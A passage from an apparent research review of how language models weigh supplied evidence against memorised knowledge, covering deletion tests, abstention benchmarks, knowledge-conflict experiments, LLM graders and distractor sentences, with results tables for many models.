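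| Qwen2.5 32B | 67 / 95 / 85 | 74 / 100 / 92 | 80 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 / 68 / 63 | 48 / 93 / 76 | 37 / 73 / 71 | 45 / 93 / 74 |

On FEVER, Llama kept 56% of its starting accuracy after one deletion and 32% after four, while GPT-4o-mini kept 45% and 22%. The models switched between "supported" and "refuted" in at most 3% of cases, so most of the lost accuracy came from answers changing to "not enough information".

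Deng and colleagues' conclusion that these models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence is stronger than most of the table supports. Deleting sentences doesn't change a model's memory, so a verdict based on memory should survive four deletions about as well as one. But in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model had lost at least 95% of its starting accuracy by the end. Qwen kept 26% of its accuracy on SciFact after one deletion and 0.2% after four.

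Leftover evidence would produce this kind of gradual decline. The tester deletes only what the model cites, and the models' first citations covered between 38% and 75% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. The annotators also missed some, since they aimed to find enough evidence for each claim rather than all of it. A model that reads carefully might lose the sentence it cited first and then correctly cite another that gives the same fact, which would lower its immediate sensitivity. Further rounds remove these other sentences, so end-state retention is the better measure of the two. But they also shorten the document, and a model may abstain simply because there is little left to read.

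One result is hard to explain by evidence left behind after deletion. Deng and colleagues gave Llama ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER, with the evidence always present. The fine-tuned model cited 85% of the marked sentences, up from 69%, so deletion removed more of the evidence. Yet its accuracy fell only from 96% to 86% after the first deletion and stayed there through the fourth. The model had never seen a training example where "not enough information" was the right verdict, so it had probably learned always to choose one of the other two. But blind guessing between those two is unlikely to be right 86% of the time, so the model probably reached most of its correct verdicts from memory or from clues in the wording of the claims. When the team also trained Llama on examples with the evidence deleted, a method they call REAL, its immediate sensitivity on FEVER rose to 99%.

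### What remains after the deletion

A model's response to missing evidence also depends on whether other text replaces it. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) gave GPT-4o answerable questions from a version of SQuAD and allowed it to reply "unanswerable". It abstained on 5% of them when it had the right passage, on 40% when it had no passage, and on all of them when it had a passage from another question. On a set of medical questions, an older model, Flan-T5, never abstained with an empty context but abstained 92% of the time with a random passage. But on a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, no model abstained when given a random passage, and they tended to answer "no" instead.

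This matters for the results of Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, where deletion worked almost perfectly. Deswal took 40 questions from SQuAD and wrote four contexts for each:

| Context | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The supporting passage is present | Answer and cite it |
| The supporting passage is mixed with unrelated passages | Answer and cite it |
| Only unrelated passages remain | Abstain |
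| The supporting passage appears beside one that contradicts it | Report the conflict |

Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash each responded to the 160 contexts under two prompts, giving 960 responses in total. With a plain prompt, all three models abstained on all 40 questions whose evidence had been removed. They could probably have answered some from memory, since one question asks for the year of the Sichuan earthquake. But the remaining passages were about other subjects, such as Beyoncé and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and Wen and colleagues had found that such unrelated text encourages abstention. In Fact-Ablated Evaluation, by contrast, the model still sees the rest of the material supplied for the claim.

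With the other prompt, the models had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before they replied, and the smaller models did worse. Qwen abstained correctly on only 8 of the 40 questions without evidence, and in most of the other cases it reported a conflict that did not exist. Llama answered 77.5% of the questions with contradictory passages as if the passages agreed, up from 27.5% with the plain prompt. Gemini barely changed, and responded correctly to all four versions of a question 85% of the time with the plain prompt and 87.5% with the other. A scorer who checked only whether an answer changed after the evidence was deleted would have wrongly counted Qwen's false reports of conflict as signs of careful reading.

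Models are much worse at abstaining when the remaining text is on the right subject. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that leading models answered correctly and used language models to damage the question or its context in 176 ways, such as removing a necessary fact, making a name ambiguous or adding a contradiction. To check for excessive caution, the mildest versions contained only trivial damage, and the model was still supposed to answer. The tests covered more than 30 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Opus.

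When each question came with a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason on 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, it did so on 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so on 47.4%. A refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure, so the failure rates overstate how often models answered. The cases with a missing fact are the closest to a deletion test. On average, models answered 12% of those questions when they had a single document and 57% when they had several. Other documents on the same subject may offer a plausible substitute for the missing fact. Some may even contain it, although a human expert who checked 180 of the multi-document cases accepted 88% of them.

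A deletion test also needs questions with their evidence intact, because a model can avoid wrong answers by refusing too often. GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

### Questions about Mexican financial regulation

*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports the most favorable results. The benchmark contains questions in Spanish about details of Mexican financial rules, such as reporting deadlines and monetary thresholds. For 98 questions, the retrieved passages contained everything needed for the answer. Hu and colleagues tested ten models on these questions with and without the passages.

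| Model | Correct with passages (of 98) | Correct without (of 98) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 98 | 36 |

The evidence lift ranges from 63 to 81 percentage points. The formula for u in the previous section implies that these models used the evidence on 96% to 100% of the questions, if skipping it is unrelated to what they have memorized.

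Several features of the benchmark make this kind of reading easy. The models remember few of these rules, so they seldom recall a competing answer, and a guess at an exact deadline or amount is unlikely to match by luck. Each question comes with at most three passages, with a median total length of about 5,600 characters, and asks directly for what the rules provide. Models remember more of the facts in the FEVER claims. For example, a model hardly needs a document to judge the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London.

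The selection of questions also affected the scores. The benchmark originally treated 135 questions as having evidence, because the search had returned passages similar enough to the question. An audit by AI agents found that for 35 of them, the passages lacked part or all of the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B had failed 16 of the same questions, and none of those was a failure to use good evidence. In 13 cases the evidence was missing, in one the answer key was out of date, and the other two had defects that Hu and colleagues set aside for human review. Before the audit, these models scored 85.9%, and a reader could easily have read the remaining 14% as skipped evidence.

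The auditing agents could see which questions the models had failed, which may have inclined them to find fault with the evidence for those questions, although they had to support their labels with exact quotations. The perfect scores for the two models whose failures started the audit are therefore weak evidence. The results for the models that ran afterwards are more convincing. No expert in Mexican regulation has checked the answers, and language models did the grading.

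The two conditions also used different prompts. Models had to answer when they had the passages but could abstain without them, which may have lowered their closed-book scores. Hu and colleagues compared the prompts on 56 other questions for which the search had found nothing. Eight of the ten models showed no significant difference, and the other two scored 11 to 13 points higher when they had to answer, which is too little to explain a lift of at least 63 points. The lift could shrink more with a stronger model, which may remember more of the answers. Claude Fable 5 answered all 98 questions correctly with the passages, and it got 65 right without them in a separate agent setup.

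The same models read well when the passages contained the answer, but they were much less reliable when the evidence was defective. Nine of them answered the 35 questions for which the passages held only part of the answer or none of it. An AI grader found that 38% of the responses claimed support in the text for an answer that was not there, though nobody has checked the grader's count.

### Swapped evidence and hidden names

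Deletion makes a prompt shorter as well as less informative. Testers can avoid this by giving each question the evidence that belongs to another one. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, uses such swaps to audit benchmarks, and measures the difference

- ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence.

A ΔEvi near zero means that the score does not depend on which evidence accompanies the question. Shao compares this with a more common check, which measures how well a predictor can guess the labels from descriptions such as question type. The common check can miss cases where the evidence makes no difference to the score. In one artificial benchmark, the predictor reached a reassuringly low 64% of the full system's accuracy, but ΔEvi was zero.

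Shao's readers were small networks trained on each benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about current language models, but they show that ΔEvi can depend heavily on the reader. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a simple word-counting reader gave a ΔEvi of −0.01, while BERT, a small transformer, gave 0.37. A tester with only the simpler reader would have concluded that the benchmark doesn't require evidence. On a version of the HotpotQA benchmark, ΔEvi was near zero for every reader, but 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so a reader could get nearly all of them right without using the evidence.

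Of the real benchmarks, FEVER depended most on evidence, with a ΔEvi between 0.63 and 0.68 for the transformers. When the evidence was shuffled, one of the transformers abstained on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims. Yet Llama and GPT-4o-mini kept a good share of their FEVER verdicts through four rounds of deletion. How much a benchmark depends on evidence can therefore vary by system, so an audit has to name the system it tested.

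In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) left the evidence in place and hid the names. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 5 a dossier of genetic and other data on a gene and a disease, and asked whether a drug program that had completed mid-stage trials went on to the next stage. Opus 5 was right on 78.3% of 286 cases. When they replaced the names of genes, diseases and sources with meaningless codes but kept every number, accuracy fell to 53.1%, compared with 52.1% for always giving the more common answer.

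Opus 5 seems to have memorized many of the outcomes. When asked to recall what had happened, without a dossier, it answered for 238 of the cases and was right on 84% of them. Those answers matched its predictions 94% of the time. But the codes also removed legitimate information, because a model can't apply its knowledge of biology to a disease it can't identify. The 25-point gap is therefore an upper limit on how much memorized outcomes raised the score.

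Names mattered far less when the text settled the question. On 96 questions about passages from biology papers, Opus 5 scored 99% with or without the names. Brilli and Georgila then blanked out more and more of each passage. With 66% of the words gone, the model scored 87% with names and 77% without. With the whole passage gone, it scored 53% with names and 40% without. The model seems to have used the names to make up for the missing evidence. A benchmark whose passages contain little evidence may therefore measure memory, even if the same model reads well when the passage settles the question.

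### What deletion can and cannot prove

Deleting the evidence gives the clearest result when a model cannot answer without it. If accuracy is low with the passage withheld and nearly perfect with it restored, as with the Mexican regulations, the model must have taken most of its answers from the passage, since little else could explain so large a difference.

If a model gives the same answer after the evidence is deleted, it may never have read the evidence, or it may have read it before and now be falling back on memory. Fact-Ablated Evaluation does not separate these cases. It measures whether a model abstains when it should, which is useful, but not whether the model reads evidence that is present.

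Reversing the evidence can separate the two cases. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) tried both deletion and reversal on the same documents. The task was to decide whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
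|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| Only the article's DOI, a catalog code | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The figures are accuracies, and in the last two rows the right answer is the reversed one. When the abstract reported the opposite result, Gemini followed it 98% of the time, so the abstract controlled nearly all its verdicts. Deletion alone understates this influence, since Gemini lost only 8 points without the abstract because the title was a good substitute. Adding the real DOI, which might have helped a model recall the true outcome, made little difference. However, the reversed abstracts stated their results explicitly, and models may follow evidence less closely when it requires interpretation.

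A change in the answer after evidence is removed can also mislead. When Brilli and Georgila deleted the dossier but kept the names, Opus 5's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.6%. The dossier had clearly affected the model's answers, but deleting it could not show whether the cause was the data, the extra length or the presence of something labelled as evidence. Dossiers from other cases and dossiers with scrambled numbers also lowered accuracy compared with no dossier.

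When a single line added to the prompt pointed to the right answer 95% of the time, Opus 5 followed it in 99% of cases. When the line was random, Opus 5 followed it every time, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Deleting the random line would have changed many answers, so a tester who checked only whether the model's answers depended on the text would have rated it an excellent reader.

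## Experiments that contradict what the model remembers

Contradicting what a model remembers is a more direct test than deletion, because the model's answer usually shows whether it used the text or its memory. But it can be reasonable for a model to discount a text that conflicts with everything else it has learned, and how the tester writes the contradiction can determine the result.

### Building the contradiction

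The quickest method is to swap one name for another in a real passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. If a model is asked whom the country fought and still answers "Germany", it has relied on its memory. The rest of the passage stays the same, so the result can be awkward. Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

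A tester can instead have a language model write a new passage supporting a false answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked each model a question without any accompanying text and had it write a passage giving the background to its answer. They then chose a conflicting answer and had ChatGPT write a passage arguing for it. They also showed each model its own passage and asked the question again, and they dropped the question if the model changed its answer, because the original memory had not been firm.

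Other edits remove the support for an answer without offering a new one. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) took a passage stating that the Buffalo Bills won their division in 1995 and changed "won" to "did not win", "might win", "will win" or "lost". After this edit, a system should no longer give 1995 as the year of the team's last title, but the systems they tested tended to return the old answer with high confidence. Swapping one name or date for another would not reveal this failure, because a system that copies any likely-looking date from the passage would still pass.

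The most thorough method replaces every name, number and date with an invented one, as Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues did in *MemoReason* (2026). A model can't have memorized facts about an invented space program, for example, so this method measures how much familiarity with the subject helped.

### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, an early language model from Google that they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They used only questions that it answered correctly with the original passage. Their main measure was the memorization ratio,

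- M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is the share of answers that match the original passage and pₛ is the share that match the substituted name. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with Wikipedia passages, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on questions about news articles kept it up to 75% of the time.

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither version, which were common. Chen and colleagues restate one of the results as 17% original answers and 47% substituted ones, which leaves 36% that match neither. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, apparently confuses these figures, reporting that the models ignored the document about 47% of the time, when 47% is the share of answers that followed it.

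Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that can read up to 100 passages at once. They swapped the name in every passage.

| System | Passages in training / in the test | Original answer | Substituted answer | Another answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, from Longpre and colleagues | 1 / 1 | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 1 / 1 | 10% | 61% | 29% | 14% |
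| Fusion-in-Decoder | 50 / 1 | 0.3% | 82% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 100 / 100 | 2% | 65% | 33% | 4% |

Chen and colleagues trace the difference to training. When a system trains with one retrieved passage per question, that passage contains the answer only about half the time, so the system learns to answer without relying on it. With 100 passages, at least one contains the answer for 89% of questions. Jeripity Venkata instead attributes the low ratios to the volume of evidence in the test, but the system trained with 50 passages per question and tested with one had the lowest ratio in the table. The comparison is not exact, since each row covers only the questions its system had answered correctly.

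Xie and colleagues tested the same question on general-purpose chat models, including the early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Although the prompt told them to use the text, these models often kept their remembered answers when the text had swapped names, but rarely when ChatGPT had written the passages. With those passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. The 96% rate of following the text cited in some accounts of this study matches the ChatGPT result.

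Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. If a swap makes London the capital of the United States, the passage may still mention the Washington Monument, which points to the original answer. But the generated passages were also more persuasive in other ways. One stated that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited a government website and a royal palace as proof. The experiment cannot separate the effect of coherence from the effect of such invented evidence.

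They also gave the models one passage for each answer and reported a strong confirmation bias, meaning that the models preferred the passage that agreed with their memory. The bias in the PopQA results is weaker than that description suggests. A model with no preference would have a memorization ratio of 50%, and only one of the eight models, GPT-4 at 65%, was more than ten points from that. The order of the passages mattered more for PaLM 2, whose ratio was 39% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72% when it came last. A model that chooses the passage supporting its memory is also not necessarily skipping evidence, because that passage is itself evidence for the remembered answer.

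### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of knowledge conflict seem to contradict one another because they mix three situations, or regimes. In the first, the model sees a single text and nothing draws attention to its own memory, so the quality of the text should matter most. In the second, the model sees both its own answer and the text, and the outcome should depend on how well it knows the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use, which can override the other factors.

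The study tested the idea on 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, divided into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. A program wrote a one-sentence contradiction for each, such as a statement that John Farrow directed the television series *Breaking Bad*. Five models answered every question in up to four conditions:

- the question alone;
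- the false sentence followed by the question;
- the same, after a reminder of the answer the model had given without the text;
- a conversation that contains the model's own earlier answer as its previous reply, after which the user announces that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and asks again.

These conditions took 8,970 model calls, and a further test of instructions brought the total to 9,970. The table shows how often each model was right without any text and how often it then adopted the false answer.

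| Model | Correct without text | Followed the lone sentence | Followed after the reminder | Followed after its own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, but this lack of knowledge does not explain why the strongest models followed false sentences. In the reminder condition, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.3% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 98.2% when it had been right. For Claude, the figures were 95.4% and 93.2%. Only Llama was clearly less likely to adopt the false answer when its own had been right, at 56.6% compared with 83.0% when it had been wrong.

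Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the sentence 14 points less often in the conversation condition than when it appeared alone. But that condition added both an earlier reply and the user's announcement that a source disagreed, and the announcement may itself make a model less likely to follow the sentence. A control with the announcement but no earlier reply would separate the two effects. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. It kept its remembered answer only about a fifth of the time.

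In the conversation condition, the models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known, though Gemini's rate hardly changed. Claude followed it on 95.3% of the least popular subjects and 71.7% of the most popular. The corresponding rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but the paper's results give it as the rate for the least popular subjects.) When the false sentence stood alone, popularity made little difference except for Llama.

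Instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 questions, the models read the same false sentences with one of two instructions. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five followed it in essentially every case. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Even Gemini, which had almost never departed from the text in the other conditions, usually did so when told to use its own knowledge. This suggests that the high rates of following a lone false sentence mostly reflect how models interpret the request, since someone who puts a statement before a question usually wants an answer based on it.

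### Single sentences and string matching

A program scored these replies by searching them for the two names, ignoring words of fewer than six letters. It could miss a correct reply that gave only a short surname, such as "Nolan" for Christopher Nolan. It also put every reply into one of three classes: the text's answer, the model's own answer, or neither. It had no separate class for replies that give both answers and point out the conflict, though these are often the most useful. Xie and colleagues avoided string matching by having models choose between the remembered answer, the rival answer and "uncertain", but this format doesn't let models report both answers either.

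A single sentence also gives the model little to judge, because it has no author, date or argument. It repeats the wording of the question, so a model can answer by copying the name. Some of the sentences were absurd. One linked John Farrow to *Breaking Bad*, which aired decades after he died, and another named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama rejected some of these, and the scoring counted those reasonable rejections as resistance to evidence.

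Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3 and Ministral 3, on false claims such as "The capital of Poland is London". When they replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim, every model became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 points. This fits the finding of Xie and colleagues, although the passage was longer as well as more coherent. Tests with single sentences may therefore understate how much a false document can mislead a model.

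The wording of the question can matter even more. Qwen3-14B's use of memory differed by 95 points between a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", even though the false statement was the same. A figure such as Claude's 99.1% could therefore change substantially with a different prompt.

Fouilhé and colleagues found only partial support for the effect of popularity. Of the 31 models, 17 answered from memory clearly more often for countries whose names are common in written text. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the effect disappeared. One possible reason is that the Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens and may have stored even rare facts firmly. Another is that the study estimated how common each name is from general text collections, which may differ from the models' training data.

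Larger models relied on memory more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found when they compared T5 models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But small models often have no memory to rely on. When asked without any false text, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of a single book in the test. A high rate of following the text doesn't show that such a model reads carefully, because nothing in its memory contradicted the text.

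### Tasks that need the text, memory or both

Most of these experiments treat the text's answer as the right one. Sun and colleagues varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller models from the Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, they collected claims it affirmed consistently across several wordings, such as that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The model then read a passage that agreed with the claim, gave a plausible alternative such as the pull of Mars's gravity, or gave an absurd one such as an alien dance party.

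| Task | Correct answer when text and memory conflict | Effect of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | The text's | Little or none |
| Answer only from the text | The text's | All models lost accuracy, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points with absurd passages |
| Answer only from memory | The model's own | GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with plausible passages and to 71.8% with absurd ones |
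| Report both views | Both | Models often gave only one view, or neither |

The models could find the conflicting statement, since they copied it without difficulty. They had trouble when they had to answer from the text and ignore what they remembered, and also when they had to answer from memory and ignore the text. Because the influence of memory hurts in the first case and helps in the second, no single level of reliance on context would suit every task.

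GPT-5.2 fell to 33.7%, whereas GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. GPT-5.5 is newer, but the materials also differed. Jeripity Venkata's prompt gave GPT-5.5 a single unsupported sentence and warned that the document might contain errors. The plausible passages given to GPT-5.2 came from datasets in which sources really disagree and both answers are acceptable. A model that adopts the other view after reading a good argument for it has disobeyed the instruction, but it hasn't necessarily made a factual mistake.

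Some questions require a model to accept one contradiction and keep the rest of its knowledge. In *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were an Italian city. A model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still remember that the tower is in Paris. Always putting the text first, or always putting memory first, would fail on such questions. The researchers tested GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about causes. When it reasoned step by step, it scored above 95% if the premise agreed with its memory, about 80% if the premise added something new, and little better than the 50% expected from guessing if the premise contradicted its memory.

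### Replacing every familiar name

A knowledge conflict shows whether a model follows the document or its memory when the two disagree, but not how much memory contributes when they agree, which is the usual case. Tighidet and colleagues studied this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and 12 questions on each. They made ten versions of every document with invented names and new numbers and dates. Rules kept each version consistent, so if the original listed fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures also had to add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, annotations and rules, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

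The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 26B, Llama 3.1 8B and two models each from the gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 families. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, every model scored lower with the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points, for a small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or dates. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Higher reasoning effort did not close the gap for gpt-oss-20b, which was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

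Models might fail on the altered article because they skip the document and recall an answer that is correct only for the original. For example, if the altered document changes a mission's dates, a model that answers from memory should give the real mission's length. Tighidet and colleagues therefore checked how often a wrong answer on an invented version matched the correct answer for the original. Among failed reasoning questions, the average rate was between 1.0% and 3.2%, depending on the model.

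This result alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing every name removed Apollo from the document and left little to prompt the model's memory of the real program. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a second test on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which they kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The wrong answers still matched the real facts only 2.0% to 3.2% of the time. Simple recall therefore explains very few of the errors, since models reciting remembered answers to the original questions should have done the same here, where the familiar names were still in place.

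Memory could still interfere in less visible ways. A model might use a remembered launch year partway through a calculation and get an answer that matches neither version of the document. Familiar names may also make a text easier to follow. The study also varied how many of the names, numbers and dates it replaced. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose to about half, then partly recovered when all of them were invented. Mixing real and invented details thus seems to cause more errors than inventing all of them, as we would expect if the text conflicted with the model's memory.

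### The grader's own memory

Researchers often use a language model to grade free-text answers, but what the grader learned in training can affect its grades. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage on toothache recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the correct answer according to the passage was yes. A model repeated the passage's advice, and the grader, GPT-4o, marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

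Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, show how much a grading model can distort a measured effect. They asked nine open models to turn short lists of claims about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, some combined real names into false claims, and some used invented names. A grading model then scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its list.

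With Kimi K3 as the grader, false lists scored 0.049 points lower than true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the difference was 0.177 points, although both models graded the same texts. DeepSeek's scores alone would have suggested that models write less faithfully when they don't believe their input. But DeepSeek was the less reliable grader. On 108 answers set aside for checking, its agreement with human scores was 0.35, compared with 0.71 for Kimi.

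Even Kimi's smaller figure may overstate the effect. On a sample that people also graded, Kimi scored texts based on true lists 0.35 points higher than the human graders did, but texts based on false lists only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the effect Kimi measured. It can't be subtracted directly from Kimi's figure because the human-graded sample was specially balanced, but the remaining effect could easily be zero.

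In some individual cases, what the model remembered did override the input. When a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to preserve every value. Such cases are easy to recognise because the remembered fact appears in the output. Small differences in average scores are much harder to interpret. A study that relies on them needs human grades for both the true and the false inputs, because a grader can agree well with people overall and still favour one kind of input.

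### When the remembered answer is right

The studies described so far mostly planted falsehoods and measured whether models accepted them. Outside an experiment, a model that corrects the date of a battle often helps the user. For *ClashEval*, a 2024 benchmark, Wu, Wu and Zou scored answers by whether they were true. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts, so that a drug dose, for example, could be anything from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much.

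The table covers the two cases where a model's choice of source decides whether it is right. The remaining answers matched neither source.

| Model | Only memory is right: kept memory | Only memory is right: followed the text | Only the text is right: followed the text | Only the text is right: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
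| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but Opus resisted incorrect ones far more often. Opus was therefore better at telling the two apart, since a general tendency to reject documents would also have made it reject more of the correct ones.

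Two things seem to have helped the models resist errors in the text. They were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from their own answer, so a dose ten times too high misled them less often than one 20% too high. This helps against large errors but leaves small ones, which human readers are also least likely to notice. The models also followed the text less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the text fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

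Whether a model should use such judgment at all depends on how often its documents are wrong. Let e be the share of these conflicts in which the document is wrong and memory is right. Claude 3 Opus is then correct in 0.585e + 0.901(1 − e) of them, and a program that always copied the document without error would be correct in 1 − e. The two are equal when e is about 0.145, so copying is the better policy if the document is wrong in fewer than about one conflict in seven. For GPT-4o, the threshold is between one in five and one in four. The share is probably well below both thresholds when a company's own handbook is used to answer questions about its leave policy, but it may not be when the document is a page from an open web search.

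These thresholds are for models from 2024, and a model that judged its sources better would have lower ones. They also apply only when the user wants the truth about the world. A pharmacist checking a leaflet for misprints needs to know the printed dose, even if it is ten times too high, while a patient who asks how much to take needs the correct dose.

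## Experiments that add irrelevant text or change its length and order

Text can change a model's answer without contradicting anything the model has learned. In the experiments below, researchers keep the evidence the same but add irrelevant text, lengthen the input or rearrange it. If the answer changes, the model may have failed to find the evidence, or the change may have interfered with something else, such as its arithmetic or recall of facts.

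Early systems were easy to distract. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of paragraphs from SQuAD. One paragraph stated that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean". Sixteen systems were scored from 0 to 100 on how much their answers overlapped with the right ones, and their average fell from 75 to 36 when each paragraph included the most damaging of up to five such sentences. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added facts such as a neighbor's shoe size to school mathematics problems. Of the problems that two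 OpenAI models could solve without the additions, the models still solved at most 18% under every kind of added sentence. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that models used facts in the middle of a long input less well than facts near either end. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) have since tested this pattern on newer models in *Not All Needles Are Found*.

The system that answered "Jeff Dean" took its answer from the wrong sentence. It treated a sentence about another game as if it were about the Super Bowl because the two had so many words in common. Jia and Liang call this lack of sensitivity to meaning overstability. Shi and colleagues also found that overlap in wording mattered, while the size of the number in the added sentence hardly did. The added sentence made their models less reliable, but the models could still solve the problems, since at least one of twenty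 attempts was right up to 99.7% of the time.

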